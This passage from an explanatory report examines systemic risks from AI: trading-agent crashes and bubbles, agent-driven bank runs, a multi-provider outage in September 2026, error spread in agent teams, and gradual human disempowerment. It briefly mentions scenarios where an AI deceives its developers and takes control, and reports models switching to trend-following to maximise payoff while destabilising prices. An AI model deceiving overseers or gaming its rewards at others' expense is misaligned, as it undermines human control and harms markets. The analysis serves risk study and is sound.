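Here *m* is the percentage fall in price when funds like this one sell 1 per cent of their holdings. If *m* is 0.2, the gain is 0.8, and an initial fall of 1 per cent grows to about 5 per cent. With leverage of 3, the fall would stop at about 1.7 per cent. With leverage of 6, the gain reaches 1. Investors who buy because the shares look cheap provide a balancing loop. If they absorb half the sales, *m* and the gain halve. They can't do this if they have the same debts or follow the same rules as the sellers.

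In the second week of August 2007, several hedge funds that picked shares by statistical rules lost heavily, although the overall stock market moved little. The economists Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo argued that at least one large fund had probably sold its holdings quickly. The sales lowered the prices of shares that similar funds also held, and those funds then sold too.

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 took only minutes. According to US regulators, one investor's program was selling futures at a pace tied to trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed traders passed the contracts back and forth, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) puts the temporary loss at nearly $1 trillion. The crash involved fairly simple trading rules, years before large language models.

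### Two kinds of AI in a run on a fund

A fund's investors can start a fire sale by asking for their money back, because the fund may have to sell assets to pay them. In a European Central Bank article, *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) tested how AI investors would behave in this situation. In their game, several independent AI agents each decide whether to redeem their shares in a fund. Redeeming gives a small, certain return. Staying can pay more, but the return depends on the fund's fundamentals (how sound its investments are) and on how many others redeem. If the fund defaults, those who stayed may get nothing.

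One group of agents used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method common in research on trading programs. In a simple version, the program keeps an estimate of what each action is worth and updates it after every result:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (result − old estimate)

Suppose staying pays 10 nine times out of ten and nothing otherwise, while redeeming always pays 5. If the learning rate α is 0.5 and the program correctly estimates the average payoff from staying at 9, a single default cuts that estimate to 4.5. The program then redeems, and while it keeps redeeming, it gets no evidence that staying is better. Q-learning programs usually try the other action from time to time, but if the other investors have learned to redeem by then, staying may really be worse.

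Anand and colleagues found that when default was possible, all the Q-learning investors redeemed even when fundamentals were strong, which was bad for every one of them. This is the hot stove effect, in which one bad experience leads a learner to avoid an option that is usually good. In research on pricing, by contrast, similar programs have learned to keep prices high together, which benefits them all.

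The other group of agents consisted of language models, which never redeemed when fundamentals were strong. They did not learn from repeated payoffs, so past defaults could not deter them. When fundamentals were intermediate, some redeemed and others stayed. Economic theory allows either everyone to stay or everyone to redeem in this range, depending on what they expect others to do. The prompt gave no reason to prefer either outcome, and identical models with identical instructions made different predictions about one another.

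A fund manager would find it hard to plan for such investors, although a partial run does less damage than a complete one. When Anand and colleagues gave each language model its own slightly inaccurate information about fundamentals, the models' predictions became more alike and they took the same action. This makes withdrawals more predictable, but it doesn't protect the fund if the models all withdraw. The comparison with Q-learning investors also depends on how each kind of AI is set up. A language-model agent that kept a record of its past losses might act more like a Q-learning investor.

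### When similar traders help and when they do harm

Fire sales are worse when traders act alike, so it matters how similarly language models trade. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's orders that responded to the gap between price and fair value, then compared the remainders. These were correlated across models, more strongly between models that did better on general tests. Whether two models came from the same company made no detectable difference.

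When many models trade, their remainders only partly cancel out because they are correlated, as with panels of AI judges. In the experiment, averaging an unlimited number of models would have cut the variance only from 0.021 to 0.010. The remainders aren't necessarily mistakes, because a sensible trader might also react to recent price changes or analysts' opinions. The link with capability is also less certain than it would be with 21 independent pairs, because the pairs came from only seven models and a single unusual model affects six of them.

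Ross and colleagues then simulated a market in one share for 100 rounds. The fair value started at 100, jumped to 120 and later dropped to 90. In each market, copies of one language model replaced some or all of the traders who bought and sold at random. The more copies there were, the closer the price stayed to fair value. With all the random traders replaced, the average gap between price and fair value was between 1.3 and 2.1, depending on the model. Similar behaviour was useful here because the traders were all pushing the price towards fair value. But they could see a signal of the fair value, which real traders have to estimate.

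When all the traders read the same false commentary, the pricing error instead rose with the language models' share of the market, reaching five to seven times its baseline level. In every round, the traders read in eight comments that the signal was 25 to 30 per cent too high and that they should use a lower value. Only 42 to 68 per cent of orders, depending on the model, then moved the price towards fair value, compared with all orders under ordinary, mixed commentary.

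Similarity therefore raised risk when the traders made up a large part of the market and shared a false source that persisted from round to round. The experiment did not compare them with people, who might also follow unanimous bad advice. It also gives little support to the claim in the title that better models do more damage. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the wrong direction most often, but the false commentary raised volatility less in its market than in the other two.

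### A fake headline and 400 agents

Wang and Saxena tested how three recent models reacted to false news. GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash each sold their whole position after one fake headline. They did the same after reading the fake press release that cut Emulex's market value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes in 2000.

Wang and Saxena then put agents that followed these decisions into a simulated market. With 400 agents, one fake headline caused a crash in every run, because each agent sold everything in a single order and all the orders arrived within one decision cycle. The headline was a common cause of the sales, not the start of a feedback loop, since the agents would have sold even if the price had not fallen.

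The study reports that a few hundred agents can cause a crash, so 400 is not necessarily the minimum. The number also does not apply directly to a real exchange, where the effect depends on how much the agents hold compared with the money available to buy it. The US brokerage Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts with trading agents by September 2026, but the number of accounts is a poor guide to how many shares they could sell at once.

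Wang and Saxena's test did include a loop. They simulated a crash the size of the one in 2010 and added 400 agents running a model that sold when prices fell. The drop deepened from 9.2 to 17.3 per cent. If a simple loop accounted for the whole difference, its gain would be 1 − 9.2/17.3, or about 0.47, well below the gain of 1 at which a fall keeps growing.

### Models that switch to following trends

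If copies of one model are dangerous together, a mixture of models might seem safer. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, found that mixtures can be unstable as well. They recreated a laboratory experiment in which six participants forecast the price of an asset for 50 rounds, using 15 different language models in place of people. The forecasts determine the price:

price = (average forecast of the next price + 3) / 1.05

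The 3 is the average dividend, and the 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5 per cent. The fair price is 60, since (60 + 3)/1.05 = 60. If everyone expects the price to stay at its last value of 70, the next price is 69.5, and the price gradually returns to 60. The loop gain is 1/1.05, or about 0.95. But if the price has just risen from 65 to 70 and everyone expects it to keep rising by 5 a round, they forecast 80 for two rounds ahead. This forecast is performative because it pushes the next price up to 79.

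Some models kept the price near 60 when they traded only with copies of themselves, while others produced bubbles, with prices above 300 for at least three rounds in a row. In markets that mixed models, the same set-up could lead to a stable price in one run and repeated bubbles in another. Bubbles sometimes formed even when only a minority of the agents used models that had produced bubbles when trading with their own copies.

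The most advanced models forecast prices near the fair value when grouped with similar models, but switched to following the trend when the other agents did. The experiment's payment rule favours this switch, because it rewards accurate forecasts and pays nothing for an error of more than 7. A model that kept forecasting 60 while the others drove the price to 79 would earn nothing. Switching could therefore raise a model's earnings while making the price more volatile.

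People also produced bubbles in the original experiment, so these results don't establish that AI would make markets less stable than they are now. With only six participants, each forecast also has a much larger effect than a typical trader's would, and nobody can profit by betting against a bubble. The results do weaken the case for using a variety of models as a safeguard, since models that are stable on their own may not be stable when combined with others.

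### Deposits that leave within minutes

Banks face a similar loop. A bank keeps only part of its deposits in cash, so when some customers withdraw their money, others have a reason to do the same before the cash runs out. Suppose a bank has cash for 20 per cent of deposits and can borrow more by the next morning. If customers withdraw 1 per cent of deposits an hour, the cash lasts 20 hours and the loan arrives in time, but at 1 per cent a minute the cash runs out in 20 minutes, before the bank can get the loan.

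In *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications*, Barr (2026) warned that AI agents could speed up bank runs. Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026) reports his reasoning. Until now, customers have had to order each transfer themselves, but an agent could detect a better interest rate or a sign of trouble at the bank and move the money immediately. If many customers had similar agents, a run could unfold within minutes, before the bank could raise cash or regulators could step in.

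Bank runs have already become faster without AI agents. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in one day. Experts cited in Crosman (2026), *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, consider an agent-driven run possible but unlikely because of technical hurdles and depositors' inertia. Many people leave savings in accounts that pay almost no interest because moving the money is a nuisance. An agent can move it for them, but only if they choose to use one and give it access to their money.

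Deposit insurance also helps prevent bank runs, because fully insured customers have little reason to fear a bank's failure. It does less to stop withdrawals by AI agents seeking higher interest, since they might move insured money as readily as uninsured money. A bank could then lose deposits quickly without any panic. It could keep them by raising its own rate, but this would lower its profits. The size of the risk depends on how many customers would let an agent move their savings without asking first, which nobody yet knows.

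### What has happened so far

No real market crash appears to have been traced to language-model agents. This is only weak evidence that they are safe, because few of them may be trading. Barr said that generative AI was not yet widely used for autonomous trading, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). Older kinds of machine learning are already widespread in trading. Anand and colleagues cite research that attributes 60 to 70 per cent of share trading volume in the United States and other major markets to algorithms based on machine learning.

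Concern has grown much faster than the evidence of harm. In the Federal Reserve's survey of market contacts, the share naming AI as a salient risk to the financial system rose from 30 per cent in autumn 2025 to 50 per cent, according to the news site PYMNTS, and then to 87 per cent in the November 2026 survey, according to the broadcaster CNA. The figures may not be fully comparable, because Yardeni Research (2026) describes the 30 per cent as the share of contacts who named a turn in sentiment about AI, a narrower risk.

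The rise from 30 to 87 per cent can't show that agents have made a crash or a bank run more likely, because the survey measures opinion rather than instability. The contacts' concerns also went well beyond trading agents. The ones CNA lists are cyberattacks, complex AI financing, and a slowdown in AI earnings that could bring down share prices.

### Breakers, permissions and limits

Circuit breakers pause trading after a sharp price move, which gives buyers time to arrive. In the flash crash of 2010, a five-second pause in futures trading halted the slide. But traders may sell sooner if they expect a pause. China introduced a market-wide breaker in January 2016 and abandoned it within a week, after it halted trading on two days and investors rushed to sell before trading stopped.

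A circuit breaker can also fail to trigger. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, the pause that US exchanges apply to individual large stocks did not begin in any of 300 runs with a fake headline. Under the exchange rule, trading stops only if the price stays at the edge of its permitted range for 15 seconds, so a brief fall may not trigger the pause. Two controls outside the language model did prevent the headline crash: an automatic halt that froze orders without input from the model, and a hard limit on losses. They also removed the extra fall in the 2010-sized crash, and the results held in 15 variations of the simulation.

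A loss limit that blocks further trading interrupts the feedback loop, but one that makes an agent sell everything once losses reach a set level would repeat the effect of portfolio insurance in 1987 if many agents used it. Limiting the size of each agent's position avoids this problem because it reduces how much the agent can sell.

Few published designs for AI trading agents have safety controls that work independently of the language model. Wang and Saxena examined 15 academic designs, and none described a way to halt trading that bypasses the model. None of the seven with public code enforced a stop-loss or position limit outside the model. These are research projects, and none of the seven releases could execute orders, so commercial products may have better protection. But a survey cited in the paper found that 72 per cent of US banks lacked kill switches or failure-reporting protocols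 for AI models.

Checking news against a second source could prevent some crashes before prices move. None of the 15 schemes both recorded where information came from and compared it with other sources before trading. Such a check would have caught a single fake headline, but it would have been less effective against the eight matching comments in the experiment by Ross and colleagues, unless the agents could tell that the comments were not independent.

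For bank accounts, Barr wants strict authentication of agents, explicit consent for each action, and technical limits on what an agent can do. According to Barr, large banks have already found agents trying to act in customers' accounts and had no way to verify that the customers had authorised them, though Infobae notes that he gave no figures. Authentication would help prevent fraud, but it wouldn't stop a run by agents acting with their owners' permission. Requiring consent for each action would slow a run somewhat, although a worried customer would probably approve the transfer.

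Limits on how fast agents can move money would have a more predictable effect. If agents could move no more than 5 per cent of an account's initial balance an hour, the bank in the example would have at least four hours before its cash ran out, as long as customers did not withdraw money themselves. Customers might prefer a bank without such a limit, so regulators would probably have to apply it to every bank. Banks would also have to recognise when an agent was using a customer's login, or they could not limit the agent without also limiting the customer.

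## Failures that spread through shared infrastructure and between agents

Limiting how fast agents can withdraw money gives a bank time to find cash. Computer services can also face more demand than they can meet, sometimes because a rival has just failed.

Failure can spread between AI services in two main ways. One is a common cause, such as a power cut that stops two chatbots running in the same data centre. The other is a cascade, which can happen even if the chatbots share no equipment. When one stops working, its users may switch to the other, and the extra load can make that one fail too.

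### Load that moves to the survivors

Suppose three services each carry 80 units of work and have capacity for 100. When one fails, its users split evenly between the other two, which now receive 120 units each. Both fail, although neither had a fault of its own. If each had a capacity of 120, they would just cope. More generally, if *n* services each carry a load *L* and *f* of them fail, each survivor receives:

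*L* × *n*/(*n* − *f*)

If three services each carry a load of 80, one failure raises the load on each of the other two to 120, and two failures raise the load on the remaining one to 240. Services that can each handle 120 can therefore withstand one failure but not two at once.

The example assumes that everyone switches immediately. If half the displaced users waited, each surviving service would receive 100 units and keep running, but software that switches automatically would not wait. The example also assumes that an overloaded service stops completely, but a service can turn away excess work, which engineers call load shedding. If each survivor refused 20 of its 120 units, the two would still complete 200 of the original 240.

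Programs usually repeat a request that fails, and this can prolong an overload. Suppose a service can handle 100 requests a minute but receives 120 new ones each minute, and every request it refuses comes back a minute later. It receives 140 requests in the second minute, 160 in the third and 300 in the tenth. If new demand then drops to 80 a minute, the service still needs ten minutes to clear the backlog. To avoid this, engineers make programs wait longer after each failure and add a random delay so that they don't all retry at once.

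A backup plan can fail for the same reason. A company that sends one unit of work to the first service might plan to switch to the second if the first fails. When the company tests this plan, the second service's load rises only from 80 to 81, so the test succeeds. But if all the first service's customers have similar plans and switch at once, the load on each remaining service rises to 120 units and all the plans fail. No company could discover this from its own test, because the other customers weren't switching at the time.

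### The outages of 3 September 2026

On the morning of 3 September 2026, users had trouble reaching ChatGPT, Claude and Grok at the same time. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted that outages are common but that it is unusual for all three services to go down at once. The table gives the sequence of events in Pacific Time.

| Service | Trouble began | Trouble ended | Company's explanation |
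|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | 6:23 | 9:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok (SpaceXAI, also known as xAI) | About 6:30 | About 10:05 | An outage at its Memphis data centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex (OpenAI) | 7:43 | 8:17 for the first fault, 9:55 for all errors | A routing error |
| Gemini (Google) | 7:45, from user reports | 8:15, from user reports | No official outage |

The times come from several accounts that mostly agree. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* gives the start of Claude's outage and the end of Grok's, and *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026), from the Slovenian computer magazine Monitor, gives the times for Gemini. The accounts differ most on when ChatGPT recovered. ITPro reports 9:15, but a copy of OpenAI's status record in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) shows the incident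 closing at 9:55.

Chance alone could produce such a morning, though not often. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026) describes a study that counted bad days, defined as days when US users reported more than ten times the usual number of problems with a service. Four AI apps had 6 bad days between them in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. If the 51 were evenly spread, each app had a bad day about one day in seven, and three independent apps would all have one on the same date about once a year. This would happen less often if the spread were uneven or if the failures had to overlap within a few hours.

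The failure in Memphis is the best-established part of the story. SpaceXAI confirmed it and apologised to its "impacted compute partners", companies that rent its computers. According to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026), SpaceXAI did not name them or say what had gone wrong.

Anthropic may well have been one of those partners. ITPro reports that Anthropic had agreed to rent all the capacity of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre, and Claude's errors began within minutes of Grok's. But Anthropic also uses computers from Amazon, Google and others, and it has attributed its outage only to infrastructure, without saying whose. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) found no public confirmation that any of the outages shared a cause.

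The case for a cascade into ChatGPT is much weaker. Some users of X suggested that people who couldn't reach Grok or Claude had moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it, which fits the order of the failures. But ChatGPT failed about 80 minutes after Claude, and people looking for a substitute would probably have tried one within minutes. OpenAI attributed the outage to a routing error that stopped some users from reaching ChatGPT and Codex. Xinhua reports that the company put a fix in place after 34 minutes, and that a further period of errors followed.

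A routing error doesn't completely rule out a surge in users as a cause. Heavy traffic can expose a fault that lighter traffic would not, and displaced users may have contributed to the later errors. If displaced users caused the failure, OpenAI should find in its records that, before 7:43, requests to ChatGPT had risen well above normal for a Thursday morning.

Reports of problems with Gemini started two minutes after ChatGPT's routing error and ended two minutes before it was fixed. ChatGPT users may have tried Gemini and slowed it down, or people may have blamed the wrong service. Google never reported an official outage (Schoon, 2026, *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down in confirmed outages*).

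One failure did clearly spread from one company to another. Cursor, a programming tool that uses models from several providers, blamed its problems on the failures of Grok and Claude, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. Access to several models did not keep Cursor fully working when two of them failed together.

### Failures at shared suppliers

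When rival services fail together, a fault at a shared cloud or network company is an obvious possible cause. In November 2025 a fault at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of websites, made both ChatGPT and Claude unreachable for many users. In September 2026, however, ITPro found no reported outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud, and Cloudflare said its services were working normally.

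A shared supplier can cause enormous damage without a cascade. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Sending the update to a small group of computers first would have stopped the crashes. Spare capacity would not have, because the update crashed each computer directly and one computer's crash didn't bring down the next.

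The AWS failure of October 2025 started with a common cause and then developed a reinforcing loop. According to Amazon, a conflict between two copies of an automated program erased the internet address of a widely used database service in Northern Virginia. Engineers restored the address in under three hours, but by then the system that manages Amazon's servers had lost its connection with many of them. It tried to reconnect to so many at once that attempts timed out and went back into the queue, which grew longer and caused more timeouts. Engineers broke the loop by limiting new work and restarting parts of the system, but customers could not start new servers normally until about 11 hours after the original fault was fixed.

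An OpenAI outage on 23 July 2026 had a similar second wave. According to OpenAI (2026), failed network maintenance at a supplier cut off traffic in one region. Service began to recover after three and a half hours, but then the supplier's automatic protection against denial-of-service attacks (floods of traffic meant to overwhelm a site) disrupted the network again. Full recovery took another three hours. The protection may have misclassified the returning traffic as an attack, although traffic changes during the repair could also have triggered it.

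Two other OpenAI outages that week did less damage. On 19 July, maintenance reduced capacity in one region. OpenAI reported that engineers moved traffic elsewhere and restored service within an hour. This also shifted load, but the other regions evidently had room for it. On 21 July, a supplier's mistake disrupted the database that checks logins. People already signed in could carry on because OpenAI ran the models separately from the login system.

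### What an outage does to people's work

Complaint counts are a poor measure of lost work. International Business Times reports more than 340,000 complaints about ChatGPT on 3 September, but someone who waited ten minutes and someone who missed a deadline may each have filed one. Comparing people who lost access with similar people who kept it would give a better measure.

In 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy after an order from the country's data-protection authority. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) used the block to compare programmers in Italy with programmers elsewhere in Europe on the code-sharing site GitHub. Experienced programmers in Italy became less productive at routine tasks, while less experienced ones produced more and better code for a short time.

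Investors also appear to have relied on ChatGPT. Cheng, Lin and Zhao found in *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?* that stock trading volume fell during ChatGPT outages. This shows that an outage at one company can change behaviour across a market, though less trading isn't necessarily a loss.

Both studies cover a period when people mostly used chatbots for advice or short pieces of work. Companies have since given AI agents much longer tasks, so the same outage could now interrupt more work. But the loss could be smaller than expected if people do other work during the outage and catch up later. Estimating it would require records of finished work over several days, not just while the service is down.

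### How many neighbours it takes

In a load cascade, a service fails when its load passes its capacity. Other cascades depend on how many neighbours have already changed. A company may leave a supplier only after several of its partners have left, and an agent may accept a claim only once enough other agents repeat it. *A Simple Model of Global Cascades on Random Networks* (Watts, 2002) models this kind of spread.

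Each member of Watts's network switches when the share of its neighbours that have switched reaches a threshold. If the threshold is one fifth, a member with four neighbours switches as soon as one of them does, but a member with ten neighbours switches only after two have. A small shock can therefore spread only through members with five neighbours or fewer, which Watts calls vulnerable.

Whether the shock keeps spreading depends on how many further vulnerable members each switch reaches. In a large random network with an average of *z* neighbours and a threshold of one fifth, this number is:

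*z* × (chance that a Poisson variable with mean *z* is 3 or less)

The Poisson distribution describes how many connections members have when links form at random. The cutoff is 3 because a vulnerable member has at most five neighbours, and the formula subtracts the link through which the change arrives and one link through which it leaves. The result works like a loop gain. When it is above 1, a small shock can grow into a cascade across the network.

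| Average neighbours | Further vulnerable members reached |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 1.94 |
| 5 | 1.33 |
| 6 | 0.91 |

Adding connections therefore helps a shock spread at first but later helps to stop it. A shock runs out of neighbours to reach when there are very few links, and when there are many, one neighbour's change has too little influence to pass the shock on. Watts found that just below the upper limit (about 5.8 neighbours here), most shocks disappear but a rare one spreads through nearly the entire network, so a long record without a serious cascade is weak evidence that such a network is safe.

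Extra connections protect an agent only if the threshold for misleading it is a share of its neighbours. If one bad message is enough to mislead an agent, however many good ones it receives, each added connection only gives the error another path.

### Errors that agents accept as evidence

AI agents often work in teams, in which one gathers facts, another analyses them and a third writes the result. An error can spread when agents count each other's statements as independent evidence. Suppose each agent is right 80 per cent of the time, or odds of 4 to 1. If five agents independently reach the same yes-or-no answer, the odds that it is right are 4⁵ to 1, or 1,024 to 1. If four of them copied the first, the chance of error is still 20 per cent, but an agent that treats all five answers as independent would put it at about 0.1 per cent.

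Errors also build up along a chain of agents. If each of ten agents introduces an error into 2 per cent of the correct work it receives and never corrects an inherited one, about 18 per cent of the final results are wrong. If each agent catches half the errors it inherits, the share levels off at just under 4 per cent. If the agents have similar blind spots and catch only a tenth, the share reaches about 12 per cent after ten agents and would keep rising in a longer chain.

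A team's structure can change how much damage a faulty agent does. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, put mistakes into agents' work on four kinds of task. Performance fell by 5.5 per cent in teams where one agent directed others that could also talk to each other, and by 10.5 and 23.7 per cent in the two other structures tested. Adding an agent to inspect and correct messages also helped, and in the best case recovered 96.4 per cent of the errors.

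Those percentages measure the quality of the final work, not how many agents accepted a mistake. A hierarchy also depends heavily on its directing agent. If that agent gets a fact wrong, every agent below it may start from the same error.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team. It reports that agents working in parallel without communicating amplified errors 17.2 times, while teams with a central coordinator to combine their work amplified them 4.4 times. The parallel agents couldn't mislead one another, so the larger figure reflects a lack of checking, not contagion. The lower figure for coordinated teams is good evidence that a checkpoint helps, although those teams still amplified errors.

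A checking agent works best when it has information the other agents lack. It could run the code, open the original document or query a database, without first reading the team's conclusion. A second copy of the same model that reads only the team's summary is a poor check, because it will probably make the same mistakes. Teams can also attach the original source to each claim, so five agents repeating one web page count as one piece of evidence.

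### Why later outages could do more damage

An outage of the same length can do more harm as people rely more on AI. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 claims a day and uses AI to settle them. In the first year, its staff can still settle 600 a day by hand, so a one-day outage leaves a backlog of 400. Some years later, after experienced staff have left and others have lost practice, the staff can settle only 300, so the same outage leaves a backlog of 700. If the insurer can settle 1,100 claims a day once service returns, it clears the first backlog in four days and the second in seven.

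Outages can also have a balancing effect, since they give companies a reason to keep a manual fallback. A very reliable service weakens that reason. Staff regularly practise working without a service that fails once a month, but some will never have worked without one that fails once in five years. Planned drills can replace the missing practice, though the company loses some output each time.

Concentration among suppliers makes failures larger without necessarily making them more common. Suppose ten suppliers each serve a tenth of all companies, and each is down on 1 per cent of days. On an average day, 1 per cent of companies have no service. The average is the same if one supplier with the same failure rate serves everyone, but all companies then lose service at once, three or four times a year. On those days, they can't send urgent work to one another, and their customers can't turn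 to a competitor.

Each company may still have good reason to choose the dominant supplier. If that supplier is down on only 0.2 per cent of days, a company that switches from one that is down on 1 per cent cuts its expected downtime by four fifths. The switch also makes a joint failure larger, but most of that added harm falls on others, so it is another externality.

Spare capacity is expensive. In the example with three services, handling 240 units of work takes a total capacity of 360 units to survive one failure and 720 to survive two. The extra capacity needed to survive one failure shrinks as the number of services grows, and eleven equal services need only 10 per cent more than their normal load. But spare capacity helps only if customers can switch services. A company that has tuned its instructions and tests to one model may get worse results from another, and if two services rent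 the same data centre, an outage there could disable both, including their spare capacity.

Isolation costs less in some cases, but it uses capacity less efficiently. An operator can divide a service into ten separate sections so that a fault in one affects only a tenth of users, but each section then needs enough capacity for its own busiest periods. If demand in each section averages 100 units and varies independently with a standard deviation of 10, a margin of three standard deviations requires 130 units per section, or 1,300 in all. That is about 19 per cent more than the 1,095 or so that a single pool would need with the same margin, because in a pool, busy periods in some sections would coincide with quiet ones in others.

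Competing providers have little reason to pay for enough spare capacity to cover a rival's failure, because much of it would sit idle until then. Customers could pay to reserve it. A provider might sell the same reserve to customers of several rivals, assuming they would seldom need it at the same time. This would lower the price, but the reserve would be too small if two rivals failed at once.

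## Whether these loops could combine into a catastrophe

Engineers can usually end an AI outage within hours, but if people gradually lost influence over the economy, culture and government, they could also lose the means of getting it back. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could permanently end human control over the future, even if no single step looked like a disaster.

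### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why institutions serve people fairly well today. People control them directly, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people, so those in charge have a reason to keep them healthy, educated and cooperative. For example, a government that relies on income tax collects more when workers earn more, and a ruler needs willing soldiers to break up a protest.

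Rentier states, which get much of their revenue from resources such as oil, are a partial test of this idea. Their rulers depend less on taxes and often give citizens less say. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions can survive a large state income that does not come from citizens.

AI could reduce the need for people in three areas at once:

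- In the economy, firms would need fewer workers, and people with lower wages would have less influence as customers over what firms make.
- In culture, AI could write, select and spread ideas that until now needed human minds to carry them, so ideas that harm people might spread more easily.
- In government, AI could replace officials, police and soldiers, who can refuse an order or tell the public about it.

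People often use their influence in one area to defend themselves in another. When wages fall, for example, they can vote for a higher minimum wage. Kulveit and colleagues think this defence could fail because losing influence in one area also weakens people in the others. Unemployed people have less money for campaigns, and a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to regulate them. Media written by AI could also make this loss of influence seem normal.

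The argument has six premises, and the evidence for the later ones is much weaker.

| Premise | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Economies, cultures and states broadly serve people | Observed, with large exceptions | Living standards and political rights in many countries |
| They do so partly because they need people | Partly observed | Rentier states, though other causes may explain the pattern |
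| They would serve people less if AI replaced them | Modelled for the economy, conjectured for culture and the state | Models of layoffs and falling demand |
| AI would follow existing harmful incentives more effectively | Observed on a small scale | Recommender systems that keep people watching late at night |
| Losses in one area would weaken people in the others | Conjectured at the scale required | Wealth already buys some political influence |
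| The losses would become permanent | Conjectured | No precedent |

The argument could hold without the fourth premise, but it depends on the other five. Someone who thought each of those five was 80 per cent likely, given the ones before it, would give the conclusion a probability of only about 33 per cent.

### No AI has to seek power

Gradual disempowerment could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, whereas many accounts of AI catastrophe involve a system that deceives its developers and takes control. For example, a firm's AI might cut the wage bill, a trade association's AI might draft laws that suit its members, and a ministry's AI might settle benefit claims with fewer staff. Together, these systems would reduce people's influence in a way that nobody chose.

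In a January 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, David Duvenaud, one of the paper's co-authors, argued that people could be disempowered even if developers solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) similarly treats systemic risks as threats that no single actor intends. Testing each model before release would not reveal such a threat, because every model could pass.

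### Two loops that grow only together

Loops that would die out separately can grow when they are connected. Suppose one loop runs through the economy, where people with less income have less bargaining power and so lose more income. Another runs through politics, where people with less influence get rules that reduce it further. Each has a gain of 0.8, and on every trip each also passes 0.3 of its change to the other:

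next economic loss = 0.8 × economic loss + 0.3 × political loss

next political loss = 0.3 × economic loss + 0.8 × political loss

If both losses start at 1, both are 1.1 after one trip, so the joint gain is 1.1. The table shows what happens when only the economic loss starts at 1.

| Trips | Economic loss, loops separate | Economic loss, loops connected | Political loss, loops connected |
|---|---|---|---|
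| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 0.17 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 3.36 | 3.36 |

The economic loss shrinks for the first three trips even when the loops are connected. An economist who watched only the economic loop would probably conclude that the problem was going away.

If two reinforcing loops would each die out alone, their joint gain exceeds 1 when the product of the strengths of the two links between them is greater than (1 − first gain) × (1 − second gain). Here the product is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and the threshold is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the joint gain exceeds 1. If the economy affected politics but politics had no effect on the economy, the product would be zero and both losses would eventually die out.

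These numbers are illustrative. Kulveit and colleagues describe how the economy, culture and the state could reinforce one another, but they do not estimate the gains or the strength of the links. Their argument holds only if the links run in both directions and are strong enough, which is a much stricter condition than the three areas affecting one another.

### Slow erosion and sudden collapse

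Gradual disempowerment does not require a final crisis, since people might remain numerous and even prosperous while losing any real say in what happens. In other accounts, slow damage leads to a sudden collapse. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes small disruptions that wear down a society's resilience until a critical event causes a catastrophe. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises a scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and the loss of rights combine in this way.

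Research on other global catastrophes helps explain why the same shock can be harmless at one time and disastrous at another. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a hazard, such as a war or an eruption, from the vulnerability of the system it hits. Feedback within the system can amplify the damage far beyond the direct impact.

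Loss of skill can make a system vulnerable in this way. In the earlier insurance example, an outage left a larger backlog once staff had lost practice. If AI organised food deliveries for a city that held only a few days' food, the same loss of practice could turn a week-long outage from a nuisance into an emergency. Arnscheidt and colleagues call a danger that becomes active only in certain future conditions a "latent risk". Lost skill is one such risk, since it does no harm while the AI works.

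Arnscheidt and colleagues identify three trends that they think have made the world more vulnerable: closer connections, less diversity and greater reliance on technology. They compare closer connections to tying together 100 ladders that lean against a wall. Each ladder becomes less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once.

The framework explains how a catastrophe could happen but does not show that AI is likely to cause one. Arnscheidt and colleagues cite work by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues for the claim that AI could destabilise societies before it matches human abilities, so their own paper adds no independent evidence on that point.

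### What else would have to fail

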